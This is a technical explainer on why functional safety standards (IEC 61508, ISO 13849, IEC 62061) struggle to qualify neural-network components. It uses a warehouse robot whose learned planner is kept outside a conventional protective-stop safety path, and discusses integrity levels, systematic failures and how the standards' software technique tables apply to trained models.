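# Learned controllers and functional safety: why IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 struggle to qualify them, and how they are kept outside the safety function

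## Safety functions, integrity levels and the three standards

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a device acting correctly at the right moment. An introductory guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) gives the example of an electric motor. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it does not count as functional safety because it does not have to act.

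The main standards for industrial machines are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in every industry, and IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, which cover machinery. All three require a manufacturer to show that the hardware of a safety function fails rarely enough and that people specified, designed and checked the function properly. The second requirement is difficult to meet with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from data and not from a written design. Engineers who use one therefore usually let it run the machine and leave safety to conventional equipment.

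### A warehouse robot and its protective stop

One example is a mobile robot that carries pallets between racks and packing stations in a warehouse where people also walk. Its learned planner is a neural network that takes in camera images, the robot's position and its destination, and outputs a speed and a steering angle several times a second. A safety laser scanner mounted low on the front sweeps a beam across the floor ahead and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. When the scanner detects anything inside a fixed zone in front of the robot, called the protective field, it signals a small safety controller. The controller cuts power to the drive motors and spring-loaded brakes close, which is called a protective stop. The stop guards against a realistic accident. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021), a review of standards for AI in the workplace, includes a guided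 vehicle hitting a worker as one of its four use cases from production.

Unlike that of ordinary control software, the planner's behaviour comes from training. The planner is a neural network, a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. During training, a program runs the formula on recorded or simulated situations, measures how far the output is from what the developers wanted, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many thousands of times. During inference, which takes place later in the warehouse, the parameters stay fixed and a computer evaluates the formula on each new set of sensor readings. The developers chose the network's structure, the training data and the measure of error, but they did not write down what the robot does when somebody steps out from behind a rack.

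In IEC 61508, the chassis, wheels, motors and load are the equipment under control (EUC), the machine whose hazards must be controlled. The planner belongs to the EUC control system, as do the motor electronics that carry out its commands. The protective stop is a safety function, which the standard defines in terms of one specific hazardous event and a safe state that the function must reach or keep. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats this definition. For the protective stop, the event is the robot running into a person in its path, and the safe state is the robot standing still with the brakes on.

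Standing still is a convenient safe state because the robot reaches it by losing power, except on a ramp or with a load in the air, where gravity can still move the robot or its load. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a handbook on ISO 13849 from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, therefore calls for extra measures on vertical axes, such as a mechanical brake.

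The scanner, safety controller, power contactors and brakes form the safety path. IEC counts everything from the sensor to the final actuator as part of the safety-related system, so even an excellent scanner gives little protection if the brakes are worn out. The planner is not on this path. It will normally steer around people too, and the scanner may then have little to do, but nobody claims safety credit for that. A manufacturer could claim it, because IEC's guide allows a control system to carry out safety functions itself, but the control system then becomes a safety-related system and must meet all the requirements for one.

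### From a hazard to a required level

Designers first try to make the machine itself less dangerous, for instance by making the robot slower or lighter. They then add protective devices, such as scanners, and finally give the user instructions. Functional safety belongs to the second step. It begins with a hazard analysis, which determines what the safety function must do, and a risk assessment, which determines how certain it must be that the function will do it. IEC keeps these two questions strictly separate.

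IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Its functional safety specification consists of two requirements. The first, from the analysis, is that if somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. The second, from the assessment, is that this function needs safety integrity level 2.

The same can be done for the robot with some invented but plausible figures. Say it drives at up to *v* = 1.5 m/s, that *t* = 0.2 s pass between a person entering the field and the brakes taking hold, and that the brakes slow the robot at *a* = 1.5 m/s². The stopping distance is then

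*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 0.30 m + 0.75 m = 1.05 m.

A protective field 1.2 m long leaves a small margin. A real design would add allowances for measurement error, brake wear and people who walk towards the robot. The safety function is therefore that when an object enters the field, the safety controller cuts the drive power and applies the brakes, and the robot stops within 1.05 m, a distance anyone can check with a tape measure.

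For the second question, ISO 13849-1 has a decision tree called the risk graph. As Hauke and colleagues describe it, the designer asks whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long (for example, more than once every fifteen minutes), and whether a person could still get out of the way. A loaded pallet robot can crush a foot and injure it permanently, and people walk the aisles all day, but the robot moves at about walking pace, and in an open aisle most people can step aside. With those answers the graph leads to performance level d, the second highest of five. If people could not get out of the way, the result would be level e. Hauke and colleagues reach that level for a paper-cutting guillotine, whose operator has to line up the stack exactly where the knife comes down.

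IEC 62061 instead has the designer score how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is and how hard it is to avoid harm. The designer then looks up the sum of the three scores in a matrix against the severity of the injury. In the worked example in Pilz's *IEC 62061– Safety integrity level (SIL)*, scores of 4, 5 and 5 add up to 14, which at severity 3 means SIL 3 or performance level e.

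Both methods leave room for judgement. Two competent people can disagree, for example, about whether a warehouse worker "could get out of the way". Type C standards leave less room because each sets detailed safety requirements for one kind of machine, such as industrial trucks. Becker and colleagues consider them the most important standards in practice for the same reason. A robot manufacturer would consult them first.

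### The levels in numbers

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4, and each grade covers a tenfold range of failure probabilities. There are two sets of ranges because some safety functions have to act much more often than others. An emergency shutdown in a chemical plant may not have to act for years. IEC 61508 places functions that have to act no more than once a year in low demand mode, where the measure is the average probability that the function fails when it is needed (PFDavg). The robot's protective stop may have to act dozens of times in a shift, which puts it in high demand mode. The measure for high demand mode, and for continuous mode, in which the function works all the time, is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). The software company itemis lists the ranges as follows.

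| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand or continuous: PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

One measure is not enough, because more frequent inspections help a shutdown valve but not the robot. Suppose the valve develops dangerous faults at a constant rate λ, and these are found only at inspections, which take place at intervals of *T*. At time *t* after an inspection, the probability that the valve has failed is about λ*t*, which averages λ*T*/2 over the interval. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly inspections (8,760 hours), PFDavg is 0.0044, in the SIL 2 range. Monthly inspections of the same valve reduce it to 0.00037, in the SIL 3 range. If the robot's stop function fails, somebody will probably walk into the field before the next inspection, so only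 the failure rate matters. A single part with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour then falls in the SIL 1 range, just short of SIL 2.

The scale stops at SIL 4 because IEC regards the lowest failure targets at that level as the limit of what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. For a single system, these targets are 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour in the draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025).

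ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, and uses only the hourly measure. Hauke and colleagues give the ranges and their SIL equivalents:

| PL | PFH (per hour) | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Performance levels b and c together cover the range of SIL 1, and level a falls below it. No performance level corresponds to SIL 4, because risks that high do not occur in the machinery sector.

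To check whether the robot meets level d, the designer adds up the PFH of the parts of the safety path, which does not include the planner. With 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the scanner, 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the safety controller and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the contactors and brakes (again invented, but of a realistic size), the total is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is inside the range for PL d and SIL 2. At that rate, one robot running round the clock would have a dangerous failure about once in 390 years, and a company running 400 of them could expect about one a year.

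### Random and systematic failures

The sum covers only one way in which the protective stop can fail. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which people tend to mix up. A fault is an abnormal condition that may stop a unit from doing its job, such as a cracked solder joint in the scanner. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one, such as a reading of four metres for a person one metre away. A failure occurs when the unit does not do its job, for example when the robot drives on instead of stopping.

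Random hardware failures come from physical decay, such as cracked joints, fatigued springs and welded contacts. Nobody can predict when a particular contactor will fail, but a large number of them under similar load will fail at a fairly steady rate, and the calculation uses this rate. Hauke and colleagues advise designers to take it from the manufacturer's data sheet if possible, and otherwise from established databases.

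A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification, and it will happen again whenever the same conditions occur. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation removes it. Suppose the robot originally drove at 1.0 m/s, and a protective field of 0.6 m was enough. Then an update raises the top speed to 1.5 m/s and nobody lengthens the field. A robot at full speed that meets a person standing in the aisle will now brake correctly and still hit them at about 1.2 m/s. Replacing the scanner or adding a second one with the same settings would not help, because every component is working.

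Component data do not help here, because the failure always happens under certain conditions and never otherwise. Any failure rate would only measure how often the warehouse produces those conditions. A more awkward problem is that designers can fix the flaws they know about, so the flaws that matter in service are the ones nobody has found. IEC concedes in its draft that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified".

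IEC 61508 lets developers treat the numerical target for a given level as achieved, systematic failures included, if they meet all the standard's requirements for that level. The requirements concern how people write the specification and review the design, what they test, and who checks whom. According to IEC, they are based on experience and judgement from industrial practice. So the "SIL 2" on a safety controller combines a calculation about its hardware with a record of good engineering, and nobody has derived a figure like 10⁻⁷ from a design review. This arrangement seems reasonable for methods that industry has used for decades, but its value is much less clear for methods outside that experience.

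The systematic side has also grown over time. As long as safety functions consisted of relays and valves, engineers worried mostly about random failures; Bureau of Indian Standards describes how the focus moved towards systematic ones as software took over. Software does not wear out, so all of its failures are systematic. The same goes for a trained network with fixed parameters. Its mistakes may look random to someone watching the robot, but given the same inputs the network will compute the same wrong command again. (The chip it runs on is another matter, and can fail at random like any other chip.)

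IEC 61508 has a separate grade for a component's protection against systematic failures, called systematic capability. It runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and expresses the confidence that this protection meets the requirements of the SIL with the same number, as long as the user follows the component's safety manual. The SIL itself applies to the complete safety function. According to guidance from the automation company ABB, engineers verify that a function has reached its SIL by checking its architecture, its calculated failure measure, and the systematic capability of each device that carries it out. A good result on one check does not make up for a bad result on another, so a scanner with an excellent PFH but only SC 1 is not normally suitable for a SIL 2 stop.

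A learned component has trouble with the third check, systematic capability. The computer that runs a neural network has a failure rate like any other, and IEC notes in the draft that the SIL concept can apply to such hardware whatever kind of AI software it executes. But the hardware's failure rate does not show whether the network will recognise a person in a dark jacket. To achieve a systematic capability, the network would have to meet the standard's software requirements, which were written with human programmers in mind.

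### The ISO 13849 categories

ISO 13849-1 classifies control system architectures into five categories, which Hauke and colleagues call the backbone of the performance level. The categories are based on how well a system resists faults and how it behaves when one occurs.

In categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the safety function. Category B requires components that suit the expected conditions, and category 1 adds components and principles with a good record in safety work. In category 2, the system tests itself at intervals. The function can still fail between tests, so they generally have to run at least a hundred times as often as the function is needed. If someone steps in front of the robot every ten minutes, that means a test every six seconds. An alternative is to test each time the function is needed. In category 3, no single fault may disable the function, which usually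 requires two channels, such as two contactors in series, either of which can cut the power. Category 4 also requires the system to detect single faults and to keep performing the safety function even if undetected faults accumulate.

The designer determines the performance level from the category, the reliability of the components and the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. For categories 2 to 4, the designer must also show protection against common causes that could disable both channels together. ISO 13849-1 assesses this protection with a checklist, on which the design must score at least 65 points out of 100.

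Two channels give less protection than they seem to, because a single cause can disable both. Hauke and colleagues mention two redundant standard controllers that both fail because of one overvoltage in the power supply. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), the German update of the handbook, covers the current (2023) edition of ISO 13849, which keeps both the categories and the five performance levels.

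### How the three standards fit together

IEC 61508 is the generic standard that committees build on when they write standards for particular industries. Engineers also use it directly where no such industry standard exists. Its seven parts include one for hardware and one for software.

IEC 62061 is the machinery version of IEC 61508. Its current text, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), applies to control systems that carry out safety functions on machines, mainly in high demand or continuous mode. Since the 2021 edition it has also covered technologies other than electrical ones. It does not cover the design of complex programmable electronics. A robot builder can use it to combine a finished safety scanner, controller and brake into a protective stop, but the scanner's developer has to use IEC 61508.

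ISO 13849-1 covers much the same ground but comes from a different tradition. It applies to any technology, and ISO (2026), a draft of the companion standard on validation, lists electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical systems. A designer can so treat a whole function, from sensor to valve, under one standard, which probably explains its popularity. In a 2012–2013 survey reported by Hauke and colleagues, 90% of the 715 respondents used it. ISO and IEC tried for several years to merge the two machinery standards but gave up in October 2015. The overlap does little harm in practice, because a designer can use subsystems developed under the IEC standards in a function assessed under ISO 13849-1.

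ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 are also harmonised under the EU's Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume that the machine meets the corresponding legal requirements. IEC 61508 cannot have this status, though Becker and colleagues note that people often use it when no harmonised standard fits.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on part 1 of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The new text clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component achieves, and its scope addresses artificial intelligence for the first time. In the 2025 draft, the standard applies to AI that developers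 can assure with existing methods, as it does to other software. Some other kinds of AI qualify only if they also meet additional requirements in a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and the draft offers no way to qualify the rest.

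## Why a learned component has no specification to check against

A safety controller's systematic capability depends on a record of how people specified, designed and tested it. Developers of a learned planner can keep careful records too, but theirs count for less. The argument for this has four premises, of which the first three apply to all safety software and only the fourth is about machine learning.

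### The argument in four premises

Hardware failure rates cannot account for systematic failures. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the definitions in IEC 61508, which count every failure as systematic unless it is a random hardware failure. The rates the designer adds up for the scanner, controller and brakes therefore leave out design mistakes.

The second premise is that engineers therefore control systematic failures through a disciplined process. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) states this as a principle for ISO 26262, the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508: enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level.

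The third premise is that the process works because each requirement leads to a piece of the design and to a test. Under an assessors' template from CASS (2023), a conformity assessment scheme for IEC 61508, every software safety requirement needs its own identifier, a link to the system requirement behind it, and wording precise enough to test. The validation plan needs a case for each requirement, with the input signals and expected outputs. Developers must also specify every module and test that it does nothing unintended.

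For the protective stop, one requirement might be that the safety controller opens both contactors within 50 milliseconds of the scanner's signal. This requirement is derived from the stopping distance of 1.05 m, which in turn comes from the hazard of hitting a person. A short program module implements the requirement, and a tester checks it by triggering the scanner and timing the contactors. If a programmer later changes the module, they can follow these links to find which test to repeat and which hazard is at stake. Code that a reviewer cannot link to any requirement should not be there. The requirement also covers situations nobody has thought of, since it applies to anything that triggers the scanner.

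The fourth premise is that in a learned component, the training data and the loss function take the place of the requirements. The loss function is the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose the planner's developers have *N* = 1,000,000 recorded moments of good driving, each with the sensor readings *xᵢ* and the speed *yᵢ* that a skilled operator chose. If *f*(*x*; *θ*) is the planner's speed for readings *x* and parameters *θ*, training looks for parameters that make the average squared error small:

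*L*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*) − *yᵢ*)²

The formula and the recordings are the closest thing the planner has to a requirements document, and neither states a requirement about people. If somebody steps out from behind a rack in 50 of the recordings and the operator stops, a planner that ignores these people and drives on at 1.5 m/s makes a squared error of 2.25 each time, which adds about 0.0001 to the average. A harmless inaccuracy of 5 cm/s in every recording adds 0.0025, over twenty times as much. Developers can give the 50 moments more weight, but they first have to identify which moments matter.

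Salay and Czarnecki conclude that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. It is always incomplete, and even a representative one may contain few dangerous cases because such cases are rare. They add that training does not count as verification either. Training fits the model to the data as far as the model and the algorithm allow, so the fit is not an independent check.

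### What fails and what survives

If the four premises are right, the usual reason for trusting safety software is missing for the planner. The planner may still be good. It might hit fewer people than a hand-written one, but nobody can conclude this from its development records in the way IEC 61508 intends. (Developers could try to measure its failure rate directly instead, which raises the question of how much testing that would take.)

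Engineers can still carry out much of the process, including analysing hazards and deriving requirements from them. The method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) includes identifying which failures in a learned component's output contribute to which hazards, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to components that learn by trial and error. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that even an abstract requirement such as "identify pedestrians" traces back to a hazard. Developers can also write detailed requirements for the training data and check the data against them.

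Engineers can also still write requirements for the whole machine. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a software toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, describes a formal specification for a perception component as extremely difficult to write, if not impossible. The toolkit therefore tests the component inside a simulated system, using a requirement that the whole system must meet. For the warehouse robot, the requirement could be that it never touches a person while moving, which a simulator can check on every run.

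Existing methods can also often handle the software that executes the network, which the Bureau of Indian Standards compares to the libraries and compilers behind ordinary programs. But there is no intermediate step that shows how the requirement "avoid people" leads to the particular values of the network's several million parameters.

### Five problems for verification

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists five problems that data-driven models cause for verification and validation. The warehouse robot can have all five.

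The most basic problem is that nobody has written down beforehand what the model should do. Suppose a test engineer watches the robot pass a standing worker at 1.2 m/s with 40 cm to spare. The engineer could look up whether a protective stop had worked correctly, but has no specification for judging whether the planner's pass was a fault. The recordings may well include both wider and narrower passes, so they don't settle the question either.

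Developers also cannot separate one behaviour from another. In conventional safety work, each risk gets its own countermeasures, and designers usually keep these from interfering with each other so that they can check them one at a time. Suppose the planner overlooks people who crouch at low shelves. The developers add 5,000 recordings of crouching people and retrain it. Training adjusts the same parameters that handle everything else, so the robot may now react later to people with trolleys, and the developers will find out only if they retest that too. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with general-purpose networks. Adapting one to a specific task changes its parameters and therefore its behaviour, which makes any earlier proofs obsolete. Salay and colleagues note that repeating the training can produce a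 different network even from identical data.

Test coverage is a problem for the planner. Testers normally work from both the description of the task and the structure of the program, which roughly match in ordinary software. The rule "stop if the field is occupied" appears in the program as a branch, so testing the rule also tests the branch. The planner has no separate branches for people and pallets. A single camera image passes through practically all of its arithmetic, so a tester can run every line of code with one image and learn almost nothing about how the planner behaves.

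The planner is also hard to predict, even though it always computes the same output from the same input. Attackers can change an image too slightly for people to notice and still get a very different output, and sensor noise or a hardware fault may have a similar effect. The robot might slow down for a worker under a steady lamp but drive on when the lamp flickers. Generalising from tests is therefore risky. If the protective stop works for an object at 0.4 m and at 0.8 m, an engineer can reasonably expect it to work at 0.6 m, but two good results from the planner do not justify the same confidence about the case in between.

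The last problem, drift, appears only after the robot has been in use in the warehouse for some time. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for example because the workers put on winter jackets or a technician fits a new camera. In concept drift, the correct response to an input changes. This happened with the speed update that made the protective field too short, because a faster robot has to brake earlier for the same person in the same place. The engineers can check the field's written speed assumption before they change the speed, but the planner's assumption is only implicit in its recordings. Retraining can correct drift, but it affects all the planner's other behaviours again.

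### How much of the process is lost

Most of these problems arise because the planner has no specification and people cannot interpret the network. Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect of each cause on ISO 26262. They judged which of the standard's verification and testing methods would still apply and weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
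|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

With a good specification, testers could therefore do almost everything they do now, even with a network nobody understands. The planner has both problems, so by these estimates at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. The estimates depend on two researchers' judgement and concern cars, but the results for machinery would probably be similar because ISO 26262 is derived from IEC 61508.

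Salay and colleagues had earlier found that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 lists for individual software units do not apply to learned components at all. The loss is somewhat smaller than that percentage implies. For instance, one technique bans using a variable name for more than one thing, which makes programs easier to read but has no meaning for a network. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the purpose of such rules so that developers can achieve it by other means.

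Salay and colleagues are less accepting of end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. ISO 26262 assumes that a system consists of components with their own functions, which assessors can understand and check separately. An end-to-end network has no such components, and even if researchers find something like them inside it, further training can rearrange them. They therefore recommend that the standard not encourage this approach. The warehouse planner, which turns camera images into a speed and steering angle, is an end-to-end network.

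### From fitted gains to learning in service

Using data to set a component's behaviour does not always cause trouble. The robot's motor electronics might hold the planned speed with a PID controller, a very common type that calculates its command *u* from the difference *e* between the target speed and the actual speed:

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*

Engineers can fit the three gains *K*ₚ, *K*ᵢ and *K*_d to recorded test drives. The behaviour then comes partly from data, but the formula lets anyone work out what the gains do. For an idealised robot whose acceleration equals *u*, and a constant target speed, the speed settles without oscillating if the gains are positive and

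*K*ₚ² ≥ 4*K*ᵢ(1 + *K*_d).

This holds for every starting speed, and a reviewer can check it in a minute without knowing where the gains came from. IEC 61508 can accommodate such numbers. CASS expects developers to state permitted ranges and combinations for configuration data, and the 2025 draft of the standard's software part includes guidance for systems configured by application data.

An engineer can turn a small decision tree into a specification. The tree consists of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm has chosen from data, such as whether the nearest object is closer than 0.9 m. Three questions in a row lead to at most eight outcomes, and an engineer can read all eight as rules. One rule might let the robot keep driving at 1.5 m/s as long as nothing is within 0.9 m. The robot needs 1.05 m to stop, so the engineer corrects the rule, and the corrected list can serve as an ordinary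 specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards accepts this approach and lets engineers apply the existing safety life cycle once they have analysed and validated what the algorithm found. But trees for real applications quickly become too complicated to understand, since twenty questions in a row can lead to more than a million outcomes.

Neither approach works for a deep network like the planner, which has no simple formula to analyse and no list of rules short enough to read. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) note in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that shallow models with few sensor inputs do not present the same obstacles to formal verification. A tiny network that turns a distance and a speed into a braking force could be a candidate for it. A network that takes camera images has far more possible inputs. Even a greyscale picture of 100 ×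 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Few of them look like anything recognisable, and according to *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception with simulators, nobody can describe which ones do.

If the planner kept learning in the warehouse, its past tests would no longer cover the network in use. CASS expects an authorised request, an impact analysis and new verification for every software modification, so a robot that updated itself each night would need all three every night. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes two options, a proof that allows for future changes or one that engineers update as the system learns. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) concludes that design-time checks can only be part of the solution for such systems, and calls for research on combining them with checks during operation. The classification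 in TR 5469 allows learning in service only if the component has no effect on the safety function.

### Objections

One objection is that conventional specifications are incomplete too. The definitions Ladkin quotes list human error in the safety requirements as a cause of systematic failure, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that good formal specifications are hard to write even in fields where formal verification has done well. In the warehouse, a scanner near the floor will miss a long pipe sticking out from a shelf at chest height, and a requirement about objects in the protective field would not cover it.

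This is a fair point, and it weakens the contrast between the two kinds of software. But reviewers can find gaps in a written specification by reading it, sometimes before anyone gets hurt. Once somebody notices the pipe, engineers can add a requirement, a sensor and a test, and leave the rest of the system largely alone. Developers who learn that the planner overlooks crouching people can add recordings, but they have no guarantee that nothing else will get worse.

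Developers can also partly specify a detection task. They could require a network to report every object at least 30 cm tall and 10 cm wide within 5 m, and to give its distance to within 10 cm. Salay and Czarnecki define a partial specification as a formal constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each valid input, while a partial one can allow several. Their examples include the rules that anything at least eight feet (2.4 m) tall is not a pedestrian, and that a pedestrian must still be classified as one when the image is shifted sideways. Such constraints help developers choose data, train the model, check the finished model and catch some wrong outputs during operation.

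They do not close the gap, because the network receives pixels. To check the detection requirement on an image, somebody has to know whether a 30 cm object stood 2 m from the camera. Defining a person as something with legs, arms and a head does not help much, since legs are no easier to define in pixels, and a wheelchair user half hidden by a rack may not fit the definition. *CAMUS* avoids the difficulty by including the simulator in the specification. The simulator's settings determine where each pedestrian is, so developers can state the requirement in terms of those settings. Any proof then applies to pedestrians as the simulator draws them, and somebody still has to show that real ones look similar enough.

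Others would accept the data as a specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that the data set must count as part of the specification, and that it has to be representative for the specification to be complete. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) also treats the training data for perception as an implicit specification, but says it is unclear how to state it in a rigorous language. It is hard to check whether the data is representative, because that requires a description of everything the robot can meet in the warehouse. Developers who had such a description would already have much of the missing specification.

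Salay and colleagues instead propose changing the standard so that it can require conventional programming for any function that developers can specify completely. For other functions, such as recognising pedestrians, it would replace the demand for a complete specification with partial specifications, requirements for the training data and measures of coverage. Salay and Czarnecki later made this distinction a formal decision to be taken before development starts. With suitable sensors, "detect obstacles within 10 meters" is precise enough to program, whereas "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" is not. Developers should use the obstacle requirement if it is good enough, because a system that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians. The protective stop involves the same trade-off, since it stops the robot for an empty box as well as for a person and so causes some unnecessary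 stops.

For functions that need learning, the proposal drops the third premise and needs a replacement. Ullrich and colleagues want assurance to become data-driven, for instance by continually comparing operational data with the training data, but they leave the details to future research. Salay and colleagues doubt that better data will be enough where the required integrity is high, and would also require fault tolerance there, such as several different recognisers whose disagreement reveals an error, or a set of known safe behaviours from which the network may choose.

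## What the software clauses ask for and what a neural network can meet

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, applies to software that forms part of a safety-related system and to software that developers use to build one, according to the summary by IEC (2010). The warehouse planner is outside the safety path, so its manufacturer does not have to meet these requirements. They would apply if the manufacturer replaced the laser scanner with cameras and a second neural network that recognises people in the images and signals the safety controller to stop the robot. This person detector would be part of the protective stop, and for performance level d its software would normally need systematic capability SC 2.

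### How IEC 61508-3 grades techniques

The standard has tables that grade techniques at each SIL for every stage from specification to final assessment. IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, uses four grades: highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation (a dash) and not recommended (NR). Developers may leave out a highly recommended technique or use one that is not recommended, but they have to give their reasons in the safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

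The grades for the programming language C, for example, depend on how easily other people can check the code. IEC (2000), in the part of the standard that describes the techniques, recommends plain C at SIL 1, makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 2, and advises against it at SIL 3 and 4. But it highly recommends C at all four levels if the programmers keep to a restricted subset, follow a coding standard and use static analysis tools, which look for errors without running the program.

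IEC gives no formula for combining techniques and warns that choosing them from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity. The warning matters for neural networks because developers can apply some of the techniques to them without making them any safer.

### The tables applied to AI

An annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers all nineteen tables, with comments on how each technique applies to AI. The comments often distinguish elements that do not depend on the use case, such as libraries for graphics chips, from trained models, which do. In the person detector, the code that runs the network is in the first group, and the network itself, with its millions of parameters, is in the second.

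The table below gives some of the results, with grades from the 1997 draft. IEC has since revised some rows, for example by splitting structure-based testing into four measures.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | For the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional and black-box testing | HR | HR | HR | HR | applicable |
| Configuration management | HR | HR | HR | HR | applicable |
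| Coding standards | R | HR | HR | HR | very difficult |
| Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR | more difficult than for code |
| Structure-based testing | R | R | HR | HR | possible, but less informative |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR | possible only in part |

ISO/IEC intends this annex for AI that existing safety standards can cover, so the results are probably too favourable for a deep network.

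Techniques that do not require anyone to understand the network carry over best. Configuration management, for instance, means recording exactly which version of everything is on each robot. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), extends this to the data, the development of the AI algorithm, third-party libraries and AI tools. ISO/IEC adds that developers should identify in advance which events could require a change to the model, and define their response to each.

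Static resource allocation, reserving memory and other resources before the program runs, may be easier for a network than for ordinary software. A typical image network does the same number of multiplications whether the picture shows an empty aisle or ten people, so its memory use and longest running time are fairly easy to determine. An ordinary program may contain loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input.

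Testers can also run black-box tests on a neural network. As IEC describes the method, they derive the test data from the specification, divide the possible inputs into classes that the software should treat alike, and test values inside each class, at the limits and outside the permitted range. For a scanner with a 1.2 m protective field, they might place an object at 0.6 m, 1.19 m, 1.21 m and 3 m. The person detector needs tests at the same distances, but also with different postures, clothes, lighting, backgrounds and degrees of concealment. Ten values for each of these six attributes, including distance, already give a million combinations, and without a full specification nobody knows whether the six attributes are the right ones. A pass is therefore weaker evidence for the person detector than for the scanner.

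ISO/IEC points to a partial remedy in existing standards for protective sensors. These standards, such as IEC 61496, define the detection of a person by measurable quantities. For instance, a certain number of pixels or samples must return a value within a given tolerance. Developers can trace such a requirement through the design whatever technology the sensor uses.

### Techniques that stop at the runtime code

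Coding standards, restricted language subsets and static analysis apply to the libraries but hardly to the model. A reviewer can spot a line in a C++ library that reads past the end of an array, because the rules forbid it. But if one of the detector's parameters is 0.037 and should have been 0.052, it breaks no rule that a reviewer could check.

Certified tools have a similar limit. ISO/IEC gives the example of developers who train a model with TensorFlow, a general-purpose product, and then convert it for the machine with TensorRT, which is certified. Certifying TensorRT can give confidence that the converted network matches the trained one, including any mistakes the trained one makes. The 2025 draft of the next edition of IEC 61508-3 keeps the main technique tables as a binding annex and adds another binding annex on confidence in off-line support tools. The new annex would presumably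 cover training software, but even flawless training software will fit a network to unsuitable data.

Some techniques need a different metric for neural networks. IEC suggests limiting a subprogram to about two to four screens of text so that people can understand it. ISO/IEC proposes counting a network's neurons, connections or layers instead. This limits size, but even a network of a few hundred neurons can be impossible to read. The annex is also inconsistent about the modular approach. One table lists it as applicable without reservation, while the detailed table lists reservations for five of its six measures.

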